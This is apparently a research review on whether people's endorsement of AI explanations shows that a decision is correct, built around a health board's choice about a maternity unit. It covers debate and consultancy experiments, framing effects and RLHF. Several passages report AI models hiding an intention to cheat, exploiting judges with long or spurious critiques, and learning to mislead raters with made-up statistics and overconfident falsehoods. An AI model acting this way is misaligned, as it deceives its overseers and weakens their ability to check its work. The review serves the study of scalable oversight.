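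Developers can instead train AI systems to produce legible work, meaning work that people can check. One method is the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A prover learns to convince a verifier, which learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used a version of the game to train a strong model on school mathematics problems. The model sometimes acted as a helpful prover, which tried to convince a weaker verifier with correct solutions, and sometimes as a sneaky prover, which tried to convince it with incorrect ones. As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. The legible solutions were also correct less often than those of a model trained only for correctness, a loss that the researchers called a legibility tax.

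Later work found that pressure on a model's stated reasoning can make that reasoning less honest. In 2025 Baker and colleagues, also at OpenAI, penalised a coding model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. Shah and colleagues similarly advise caution about using a monitor's reports as a training signal. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, one style of prompt also made models' explanations less faithful, even though it brought them closer to the ones people gave.

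Legibility training could also change which decisions the AI recommends. If its reward depends on whether the board can follow its reasons, the AI will get more reward for proposing extra night staff, which is easy to justify, than for proposing a closure based on 4,000 weak signals. The board would then understand every recommendation it received, but would never hear about the better ones that the AI had learned not to make.

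## How well human judges do after hearing AI explanations

A health board that can follow an AI's explanation still has to reach the right verdict. Researchers can test whether people do so by giving them AI explanations and counting how often they judge correctly. People usually judge better after hearing two opposing AIs than after hearing one, but the gain varies a great deal, and the best results come from settings quite unlike a decision about a maternity unit.

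### Questions with known answers

Experimenters can count right verdicts only on questions that they can already answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists several other conditions. The wrong answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge, since otherwise the experimenters could just ask the judge. The judge must also have something to check, which rules out a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw.

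In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes the usual design for this research, called sandwiching. A non-expert supervises an AI, and researchers check whether the non-expert's verdicts become as good as an expert's. If they do, that gives some reason to hope that an expert using the same method could supervise an AI that knows more than the expert.

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer while the judge questions it. The experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, where the judge cannot tell true answers from convincing ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that consultancy also resembles ordinary use. A health board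 that listens to a single AI adviser is in a consultancy, so the consultancy results test the simplest form of the endorsement criterion more directly than the debate results do.

### Judges who could not read the story

In the early experiments, the debaters read a short story of several thousand words, while the judge saw only a question about it, two possible answers and what the debaters wrote. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried this with human debaters and one or two turns of argument, and judges did not become significantly more accurate.

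Michael and colleagues recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team and let the judge decide when to stop. Debaters could include short quotations that the judge knew were genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

Judges made mistakes for different reasons in debate and consultancy. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a better debater might have found. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and more skilled consultants would do this more often. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did no better with debate than with consultancy.

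In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters by having them generate several arguments each time and keeping the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

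Letting human judges ask the debaters questions made no difference. This was surprising because an informal debate at OpenAI had suggested that such questions matter. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a layperson who was present throughout that debate picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding.

Hiding the story from judges makes debate look more useful than it may be elsewhere. A judge can learn a decisive fact from one quotation, so the debaters may be helping mainly by finding evidence. Khan and colleagues concede that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story.

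Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI models as judges on nine tasks. They hid a text from the judge in three of the tasks, and the others included mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when there was a hidden text, and judges who could read the text did better still.

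The maternity decision contains disputes of both kinds. If the two AIs disagree about whether a file records a transfer, one of them can show the board the file, which puts the board in the same position as a judge reading a genuine quotation. If they disagree about whether the analysis compared similar women, the board may already have all the evidence, and the experiments give much less reason to expect debate to help in that case.

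### Judges with opinions of their own

Board members will have opinions about the maternity unit, whereas nobody has strong opinions about a science-fiction story they have never read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease, such as whether homemade masks work less well than surgical ones. They gave a verdict before and after talking to either a single copy of GPT-4o or two copies arguing opposite sides.

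Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions. Consultancy changed it little, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with a consultant. Sceptical judges improved with either method, and the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues also report how judges responded when the consultant was right and when it was wrong. Adding up their figures shows how the explanation affected endorsement in each case.

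| | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who agreed with a correct consultant | 62% | 84% |
| Judges who agreed with an incorrect consultant | 39% | 63% |

The explanation made judges more likely to agree with the consultant by almost the same amount whether the consultant was right or wrong. If the consultant were equally likely to be right or wrong, a judge's agreement before the explanation would raise the probability that the consultant was right to 61%, while agreement after the explanation would raise it to only 57%. Agreement was therefore slightly weaker evidence after hearing a single consultant than before. In the debates, the side that the judge endorsed was right 70% of the time.

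Judges also made wrong refusals, though fewer. They rejected 16% of the claims that a correct consultant defended. Of the judges who disagreed with a correct consultant at the start, a quarter still disagreed at the end.

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues published the largest of these experiments, with 507 judges. It covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words. The experiment withheld no text from the judges. About half of the judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

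Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy made judges more confident but no more accurate, with 51.3% right before and 48.8% after. The results of the four experiments with human judges look like this:

| Questions | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, human debaters (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
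| Hidden stories, AI debaters (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 61% for consultancy, 63% for debate | 60% | 70% |
| Little-known science and technology (2026) | 51% for consultancy, 41% for debate | 49% | 58% |

Accuracy is lower in the last two rows, where the questions are closer to those a board might face. Consultancy also stops helping in these rows. It may have helped with hidden stories because the consultant had to support its case with real quotations, which gave the judge some reliable evidence even when the consultant was lying.

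The gain in the last row needs some caution, because the judges in the debate group started well below chance. Ignoring the debate and tossing a coin would also have raised their accuracy, from 41% to about 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. With so few judges, the true accuracy after debate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%. The nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

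Carro and colleagues then tested whether judges could apply what they learned from a debate on one statement to a different question about the same topic. Judges given the different question were 50.6% accurate before the debate and 58.4% accurate after, a difference that was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues still suggest that the benefit carried over, because these judges ended up about as accurate as those who answered the question under debate. But the comparison is too imprecise to show much, since the data are consistent with these judges being anywhere from 13 points less accurate to 15 points more accurate. A board may learn from a debate that one hospital's records are incomplete, yet not think to doubt other figures that depend on those records.

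Judges' confidence after a debate was a useful guide to whether their verdicts were right. In the 2026 experiment, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those from judges who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. In the hidden-story experiment by Khan and colleagues, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time and made up about two-thirds of the total. A board could therefore treat a hesitant majority after a debate as not yet an endorsement. Confidence is a poorer guide without a debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

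### Panels

Carro and colleagues also tested people in groups, which is how a health board decides. Two to four people read a debate, each gave a verdict, and then they discussed it for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Individual accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Accuracy did not improve further after the discussion, when it was 62.2%.

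Voting worked better. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' separate verdicts by majority, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave confident judges more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges in the experiment. They calculated both results from verdicts they had already collected, so the behavior of judges who know they are voting has not been tested. The accuracies after the debate are close to the 66% expected from a majority of three people who are each right 61% of the time and make mistakes independently.

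Discussion made some panels of AI judges less accurate. Requiring three copies of the same model to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When copies discussed a claim without having to agree, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for the only judge with the wrong answer. Panels of different models with different assigned personalities showed the opposite pattern. If people behave similarly, a board should collect written votes before anyone speaks.

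### Weaker AI judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI models to do most of the judging. Carro and colleagues got mixed results from such models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, did not significantly change the accuracy of several others, and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. They suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and the larger models could already answer many of the questions.

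*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A copy of that model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Unlike in earlier experiments, neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong. In one pairing, the proposer could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone, while the judge could solve only 12.5%.

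Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five pairings. Judges in those pairings endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The judges there also stopped checking the critic's objections against the problem and instead summarised them as testimony. This is a plausible explanation for why the critic didn't help in those pairings, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

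Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt. A board with little time might therefore need only one independent critique of the AI's recommendation. The critique would be less useful if the board merely noted that the experts disagreed, as the two unsuccessful judges did.

### The threshold

Irving and Askell's intuition is that debate helps judges above some threshold and amplifies the biases of judges below it. The threshold depends on how judges respond to arguments. Debate will make judges less biased if they drop a bias once somebody points it out, but more biased if they welcome any argument that supports it, because debaters have every reason to supply such arguments. Irving and Askell add that a wide range of judges could fall in between, and that the threshold could vary so much from question to question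 that even strong judges would often fall below it.

Some results from 2026 look like amplification. Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2% with false beliefs, and the human judges improved even though most started with the wrong answer. Starting with a false belief is evidently not enough to put a judge below the threshold. The experiments by Elasky and colleagues suggest that how a judge handles objections may matter more, and people can learn to check objections.

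Under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding independent judges makes a majority vote more accurate if each judge is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. With 101 independent judges, the majority would be right about 95% of the time if each judge were right 58% of the time, but only about 5% if each were right 42% of the time. Real judges share many of their mistakes, so a real panel would gain or lose much less accuracy.

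### What these experiments leave out

In most of the designs, the AI is wrong half the time. A health service would not buy an AI that unreliable, and with a more reliable one, the same verdict implies a different chance that the answer is right. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and judges endorse 70% of its correct answers and 30% of its incorrect ones. About 95% of the endorsed answers would be right, but so would 79% of the refused ones. A board that accepted every answer would be right more often (90%) than one that acted on its own verdicts (70%).

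*Confirmation bias* therefore recommends comparing any method of oversight with plain deference to the AI. When people knew that the AI was right most of the time, the simple methods it tested brought no overall advantage. Showing arguments for both answers did help when the AI was wrong, and oversight exists to catch those cases. A board could also divide the work between the AI and human judges. Jain and colleagues found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence made fact-checking more accurate than relying on either alone.

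The gap in ability between judge and debater has also been modest. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because they were specialised, and required little multi-step reasoning. They wrote the true and false statements themselves, without specialist checks. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed data from earlier studies with more hopeful results and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the AI did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve. In 2025 Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight between models of different strength. Debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model got stronger.

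Most of these experiments prompted the debaters to be convincing but did not train them to win before a particular judge. Whether debate works as a training method depends on what happens after thousands of rounds of such training. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues trained one model both as a generator that solved mathematics problems and as a critic that attacked the solutions, with a fixed, weaker AI model as the judge. The generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained against the judge without a critic, and it held up as training continued. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

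But the critic could write at most 150 words. In early runs without a limit, its attacks grew longer and it soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, made solutions more accurate but taught the critic to win with spurious objections. Neither experiment used human judges, so nobody knows whether debaters trained for that long against a health board would inform it or learn its weaknesses.

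### Questions of value

Nearly all of this research uses questions of fact. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, however, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held AI debates on 145 questions without an answer key, mostly moral dilemmas. In some, keeping a promise would mean breaking the law. They first recorded which side each debater favoured when nobody was arguing. They then told each debater that the judge was likely to hold the opposite view, and let it choose which side to argue.

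The debaters tended to choose the side that would suit the judge. They won more often when arguing for the side they had originally favoured, but a separate AI rated their arguments for the other side as better. The experiment had no right answers to compare against, so it could show which side won but not whether that side deserved to win. For this reason, and because the judge was also an AI, it leaves open whether people judge questions of value better after a debate.

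Michael argues in his talk that success on factual questions would not settle this. People can broadly agree on what counts as good evidence, but they want different things, and what someone asks for may not be what they would want on reflection. He proposes an experiment in which an AI helps a person work out what they want, and the person then says whether they were mistaken at the start. He accepts that an AI could manipulate someone into saying they were. Researchers would have to specify the conditions under which such a judgment can be trusted, a problem the constitutive reading also faces.

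*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests a more limited test that needs only part of an answer key. In one study, researchers sent employers about 5,000 job applications and found that otherwise identical ones got different responses depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the name should not have mattered. Researchers could hold a debate about each application and check whether the name still affected the verdict.

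Researchers could test the board in the same way. They could describe two units with the same journeys and complication rates, one in a wealthy town and one in a poor town, and see whether debate made the board treat them alike. This would expose one kind of bad judgment, but a board could treat the units alike and still put far too little weight on complications at both.

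## Wording, order and presentation

A health board that treats a wealthy town and a poor town alike might still change its mind about closing a maternity unit when someone rewords the case. Suppose 6 in every 1,000 women have a serious complication at the unit, and 4 in 1,000 similar women have one at the larger hospital. An AI could tell the board that closing the unit would prevent a third of these complications, or that 99.4% of women avoid them at the unit and 99.6% at the larger hospital. Both statements are true, but the board might vote for closure after the first and against it after the second.

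A presentation effect occurs when wording, order or style changes the verdict while the substance stays the same. These effects are a problem for the endorsement criterion, which assumes that the best available explanation leads to a single verdict. If a judge would endorse a decision after one explanation but not after another that is equally accurate and complete, the criterion makes the decision both correct and incorrect. On the evidential reading, the endorsement partly reflects the explainer's choice of words and is weaker evidence than it seems. The problem is worse on the constitutive reading, because the choice of words would help determine whether the decision is correct.

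### Same facts, different verdicts

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although the options were the same. Tversky and Kahneman explained that people tend to avoid risks when outcomes look like gains and to take them when outcomes look like losses.

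In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues found a similar effect in a medical choice. They asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery kills 10 patients in 100 at the start and radiation kills none, but after five years 34 surgery patients are still alive, compared with 22 for radiation. Some participants were given these figures as survival rates and others as death rates. Tversky and Kahneman report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that 18% chose radiation when the figures described survival, and 44% when they described deaths. Cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero evidently impressed people more than raising immediate survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

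Training in moral reasoning does not seem to help either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave versions of the disease problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the options described deaths, and 32% did when the options described lives saved. The figures for the others were 83% and 43%.

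Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effect of order, using two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one, someone diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. In the other, someone saves the five by pushing or dropping a person into its path. Among philosophy professors who specialise in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same moral rating when they read the diversion case first, and 56% did when they read it second.

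Half of the respondents were told to reflect and to consider other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took up to twice as long as the others, but wording and order affected their answers just as much. This was a weak test of reflection, since they typically spent less than two minutes on a case, and a board might do better with a week. But the effects were no smaller among philosophers who already had a stable opinion or claimed expertise on these problems.

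An explainer can also make a poor explanation more attractive by adding irrelevant information. Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, while the bad one just restated the finding. When the researchers added a sentence about brain scans that explained nothing more, novices and neuroscience students rated the bad explanations more highly. Experts did not, and they gave lower ratings to good explanations that included the sentence.

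Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect*, repeated the test with 430 people and found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. They also cite an analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect among laypeople. Comparing explanations side by side may not remove the effect. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, people could usually pick the better of two explanations, but not when only the worse one mentioned neuroscience.

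### Style in a debate between AIs

A debate might reduce presentation effects, because each side can describe the facts in its own way. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 369 people and 68 debates about detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both AIs had the same facts and could not invent others. Each participant read one debate, said who they thought was guilty, and earned a small bonus if they were right.

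The experiment used four stories, each with one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones. In each altered debate, an AI rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four techniques: fixing attention on an early point, faulty reasoning, technical vocabulary, or greater length. The researchers altered the truthful side as often as the untruthful one to separate the effect of style from the effect of being right.

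When the first speaker's side was altered, 66.9% of participants agreed with the first speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker's side was altered. Half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), is the average shift toward the altered side, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

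The size of this effect is uncertain. Liu and colleagues first showed the debates to six AI judges. They kept an altered debate only if at least one judge moved toward the altered side and none moved away, so a random change of style would probably matter less. However, a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked on its judges. The longer arguments contained an extra supporting reason, so that part of the experiment changed the substance too. In the unaltered debates, 70.8% of participants agreed with the first speaker, slightly more than when the researchers had altered that speaker's side. The measured shift therefore came entirely from altering the second speaker's side, though this may be chance, since only 72 people read unaltered debates. The experiment never altered both sides at once. Two trained debaters would have the same incentive to use such techniques, and the effects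 might partly cancel.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified the altered side. They agreed with it less often than other participants did (48% compared with 63%), but they were no better at identifying the source of the bias. Nearly half of those who read an unaltered debate also reported bias in it. Unlike in some of the earlier debate experiments, confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy, and the most confident participants were right less than half the time.

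Liu and colleagues also report an order effect. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had the same speaking order in every debate, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% depending on the story, and the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

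### Requiring the verdict to hold across presentations

The natural repair is to count a decision as endorsed only if the verdict holds across all fair presentations. Let F be the set of fair presentations of a decision D, and let V(D, p) be the verdict the judge would give after hearing presentation p. Then:

D is endorsed if and only if V(D, p) = "endorse" for every p in F

A single judge cannot give all these verdicts, because hearing one presentation affects how they hear the next. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, people's choices moved closer to an even split when they had just seen a similar problem with the opposite wording. A health service would therefore have to give each presentation to a separate panel and require every panel to endorse the decision.

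I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) reports a study that shows how this might work with three presentations. Researchers randomly assigned doctors to different descriptions of the same results for a new drug and an old one.

| Description | Doctors who rated the new drug more effective | Passes at one-half | Passes at two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% survive with the new drug, 94% with the old | 51.8% | Yes | No |
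| 4% die with the new drug, 6% with the old | 68.3% | Yes | Yes |
| The new drug reduces deaths by a third | 93.8% | Yes | Yes |

If a panel endorses by simple majority, the claim that the new drug is more effective passes all three tests, though only just in the first row. If a panel needs a two-thirds majority, the claim fails because of the survival wording. This would be a wrong refusal, since the figures, taken at face value, show that the new drug is more effective. The condition is even stricter for individuals. Each of these doctors saw only one description, so nobody knows how many would have said yes to all three, but the percentages imply between 14% and 52%.

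This condition generally increases wrong refusals. The judges in the earlier example endorse 90% of correct decisions and 60% of incorrect ones. If their verdicts on different presentations were independent, requiring three endorsements would cut wrong endorsements from 60% to 22% of incorrect decisions, but would raise wrong refusals from 10% to 27% of correct ones. If correct and incorrect decisions were equally common, the probability that an endorsed decision is correct would rise from 60% to 77%. Requiring ten endorsements would raise wrong refusals to 65% of correct decisions. Real verdicts are not independent, so the fall in wrong endorsements and the rise in wrong refusals would both be smaller. The condition also does not help with mistakes unrelated to wording, such as those caused by incomplete hospital records.

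Refusal is not always a safe default. In the disease problem, neither programme wins a majority under both wordings, so neither meets the condition, but doing nothing would let all 600 people die. Likewise, closing the maternity unit could fail under one wording and keeping it open could fail under another. The board would then need a further rule for choosing between them.

### Which presentations are fair

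The condition also requires someone to decide what belongs in F. If F includes every true description, it will probably include one that puts people off, and very few decisions will pass. If the AI's developer chooses F, the developer can leave out any wording that fails. Defining a fair presentation as one that leads to the correct verdict would be circular, as was defining the best explanation that way.

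Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper offers a better starting point. The principle behind the condition, which they call invariance, is that different descriptions of the same choice should produce the same preference. Two descriptions are of the same choice if the person deciding would, on reflection, agree that they are. This gives the judge some control over F, but only if the judge can recognise that the descriptions are equivalent. A board member can work out that 6 in 1,000 and 99.4% describe the same risk, but would struggle to confirm that two summaries of a million records leave out nothing important.

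Some presentations change people's choices because people misunderstand them. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the lung cancer experiment with 150 students. When the figures described survival, 81.3% chose surgery, compared with only 20.0% when they described deaths. The death figures were running totals, with 10 patients dead by the end of treatment, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of the fifth. Some students added them up and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. A second experiment instead listed 22 more deaths by the end of the first year and 34 more by the end of the fifth, and the framing effect disappeared.

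A board could ask its panels a few factual questions before they vote, and discard any presentation that many people misread. This would remove some presentation effects without making the condition stricter. It would not remove them all, since wording affects people's choices in the disease problem even though the deaths and lives saved are easy to understand.

Another option is to combine the presentations. *Evaluating framing effects* describes an experiment in which some people saw the disease problem in both formats at once, and treats their choices as a baseline that neither frame has distorted. In the drug study, 69.8% of doctors who saw all three descriptions rated the new drug more effective, close to the figure for the death rates alone. A combined presentation is probably the fairest single one a board could use. But the explainer still has to put something first, and a longer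 explanation involves more choices of order and emphasis.

### Framings that inform

Some changes of wording should change the verdict. "Reduces deaths by a third" is true whether the death rate falls from 6% to 4% or from six in a million to four in a million. It contains less information than the other two descriptions of the drug, so a board would have good reason to leave it out of F unless the explainer also gave the underlying rates.

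The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that even in the disease problem, the two wordings may differ in meaning. People might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. They could then reasonably prefer the first programme under one wording and the second under the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because the same words should have had the same influence when the problem came second, and experts on framing should have known that the numbers were exact. They leave open whether some other explanation would make people's responses rational.

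A choice of words can also convey an opinion. If an experienced midwife says that two more women in every thousand will come to harm, rather than that 99.4% will be fine, the board may infer that she considers the difference serious. The board would be right to give her opinion some weight. It is less safe to infer an opinion from the wording of an AI that has learned which words win votes.

Presentation can also make an explanation easier to check. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that structured explanations help people break a claim into steps they can verify. If so, a board that endorses a closure after a structured explanation but refuses it after a rambling one is not necessarily being arbitrary, because the rambling explanation may have obscured the reasons.

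The distinction is harder to draw for questions of value. A complication rate and a letter from a bereaved mother may describe the same event, but the letter may give a board member a better idea of what the event is like. On Sobel's account, an explanation should do this. The letter might also upset the member so much that they stop thinking about women who would face a long drive in labour. The board could have the member read letters from those women too, and see whether they keep their new opinion. If the vote still depends on which letters the member read first, the member may have no settled preference for an explanation to reveal.

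## Persuasive explanations that produce endorsement of wrong decisions

An explainer might sway the health board by happening to pick a persuasive letter or figure. An AI that learns from the board's approval will pick such evidence regularly, because training strengthens whatever wins approval. That includes good reasons for a sound decision, but also a convincing case for closing a unit that should stay open.

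### How rewarding agreement rewards persuasion

This is reward hacking applied to explanations, and it can happen without bad intentions. Most of an AI's explanations may be plain at first, but if the few that exaggerate or leave out an awkward fact get more endorsements, each round of training makes them more common.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training spreads a bad habit in this way. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any unwanted behaviour. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward for that response and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose that a share p of explanations are misleading and earn reward r₁, while the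 rest earn r₀. After training, the misleading share is

p·e^(βr₁) ÷ [p·e^(βr₁) + (1 − p)·e^(βr₀)]

If 10% of explanations mislead before training, and the reward is the chance of endorsement, 90% for misleading explanations and 60% for plain ones, then training at strength β = 10 raises the misleading share to 69%, and β = 20 raises it to 98%. The share would fall if judges gave misleading explanations lower ratings than plain ones. Real rewards vary within each group, and the highest rewards have the most influence under strong training. A few misleading explanations with very high rewards can therefore spread even if misleading explanations have lower rewards on average. In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement with false beliefs.

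An endorsement becomes weaker evidence that a decision is correct as misleading explanations become more common. Suppose half of the AI's decisions are correct, and training raises the endorsement rate from 90% to 95% for correct decisions and from 30% to 90% for incorrect ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an endorsed decision is correct falls from 75% to 51%. The overall endorsement rate rises from 60% to 92.5%, so a developer who tracks approval will think the AI has improved greatly. Training may also lead the AI to favor decisions that are easy to argue for. If only 40% of its decisions were now correct, an endorsed decision would have a 41% chance of being correct.

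### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in human judges. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to judge a model's answers about long passages, with a supporting argument for each answer. Ten students had ten minutes per program to judge whether it was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The judges saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Correctness barely rose after RLHF, but approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on programming.

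The middle columns of the table show how often judges approved wrong outputs. The last column assumes that half of all outputs are correct and that judges approve every correct one, so it gives an upper bound on how strongly their approval indicates that an output is correct.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | Highest possible chance that an approved output is correct |
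|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% before, 61% after |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 68% before, 59% after |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 77% before, 68% after |

After training, the model produced more convincing made-up statistics and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests. One judge was certain a program was right after it passed all four tests the judge ran, but it failed nearly three-quarters of the full set of tests.

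These results are weaker evidence than they first seemed that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, although researchers often cite them for that claim. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that in the original code, the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, and the model being trained usually saw too little of it to answer the question. A model that cannot work out the right answer can improve its score only by sounding right. When they corrected both problems in one of the three set-ups and trained a newer model, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but they did not repeat the human study. When they withheld the information again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose, as the original model's had, so the original effect also depended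 on other details.

Wen and colleagues defended their use of a reward model that never sees the passage as realistic, since human raters often lack time to check a long text. This is debatable as a description of ordinary training, but it fits the endorsement criterion rather well, because a board that cannot read a million records is in much the same position as the reward model. The comparison fails for the AI advising the board, which would have the records and could learn to be right. The human results are therefore best read as a bad case, in which the reward no longer tracks correctness and the AI can improve little except its persuasiveness.

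A firm tone can also win approval. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) examined deceptive answers from a model that had not been told to deceive, before and after training on preferences between answers. The share of deceptive answers that committed strongly to the falsehood rose from 5% to 40% on one benchmark and from 8% to 37% on another, while the model's reported belief in its answers hardly changed. A board that takes a firm tone as a sign of good evidence would find a bad recommendation more convincing when it is stated firmly.

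### Facts, fabrications and corrections

An explanation full of facts is particularly persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion by 19 models, using 76,977 adults in the UK and 707 political issues. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to nearly 11, a larger gain than from storytelling or appeals to moral values. But under that instruction, only 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

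Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations under those conditions contained 22 checkable claims on average, of which about 30% were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was fewer than six claims, with 16% inaccurate. This works out to six or seven false claims per conversation, compared with roughly one across all conditions.

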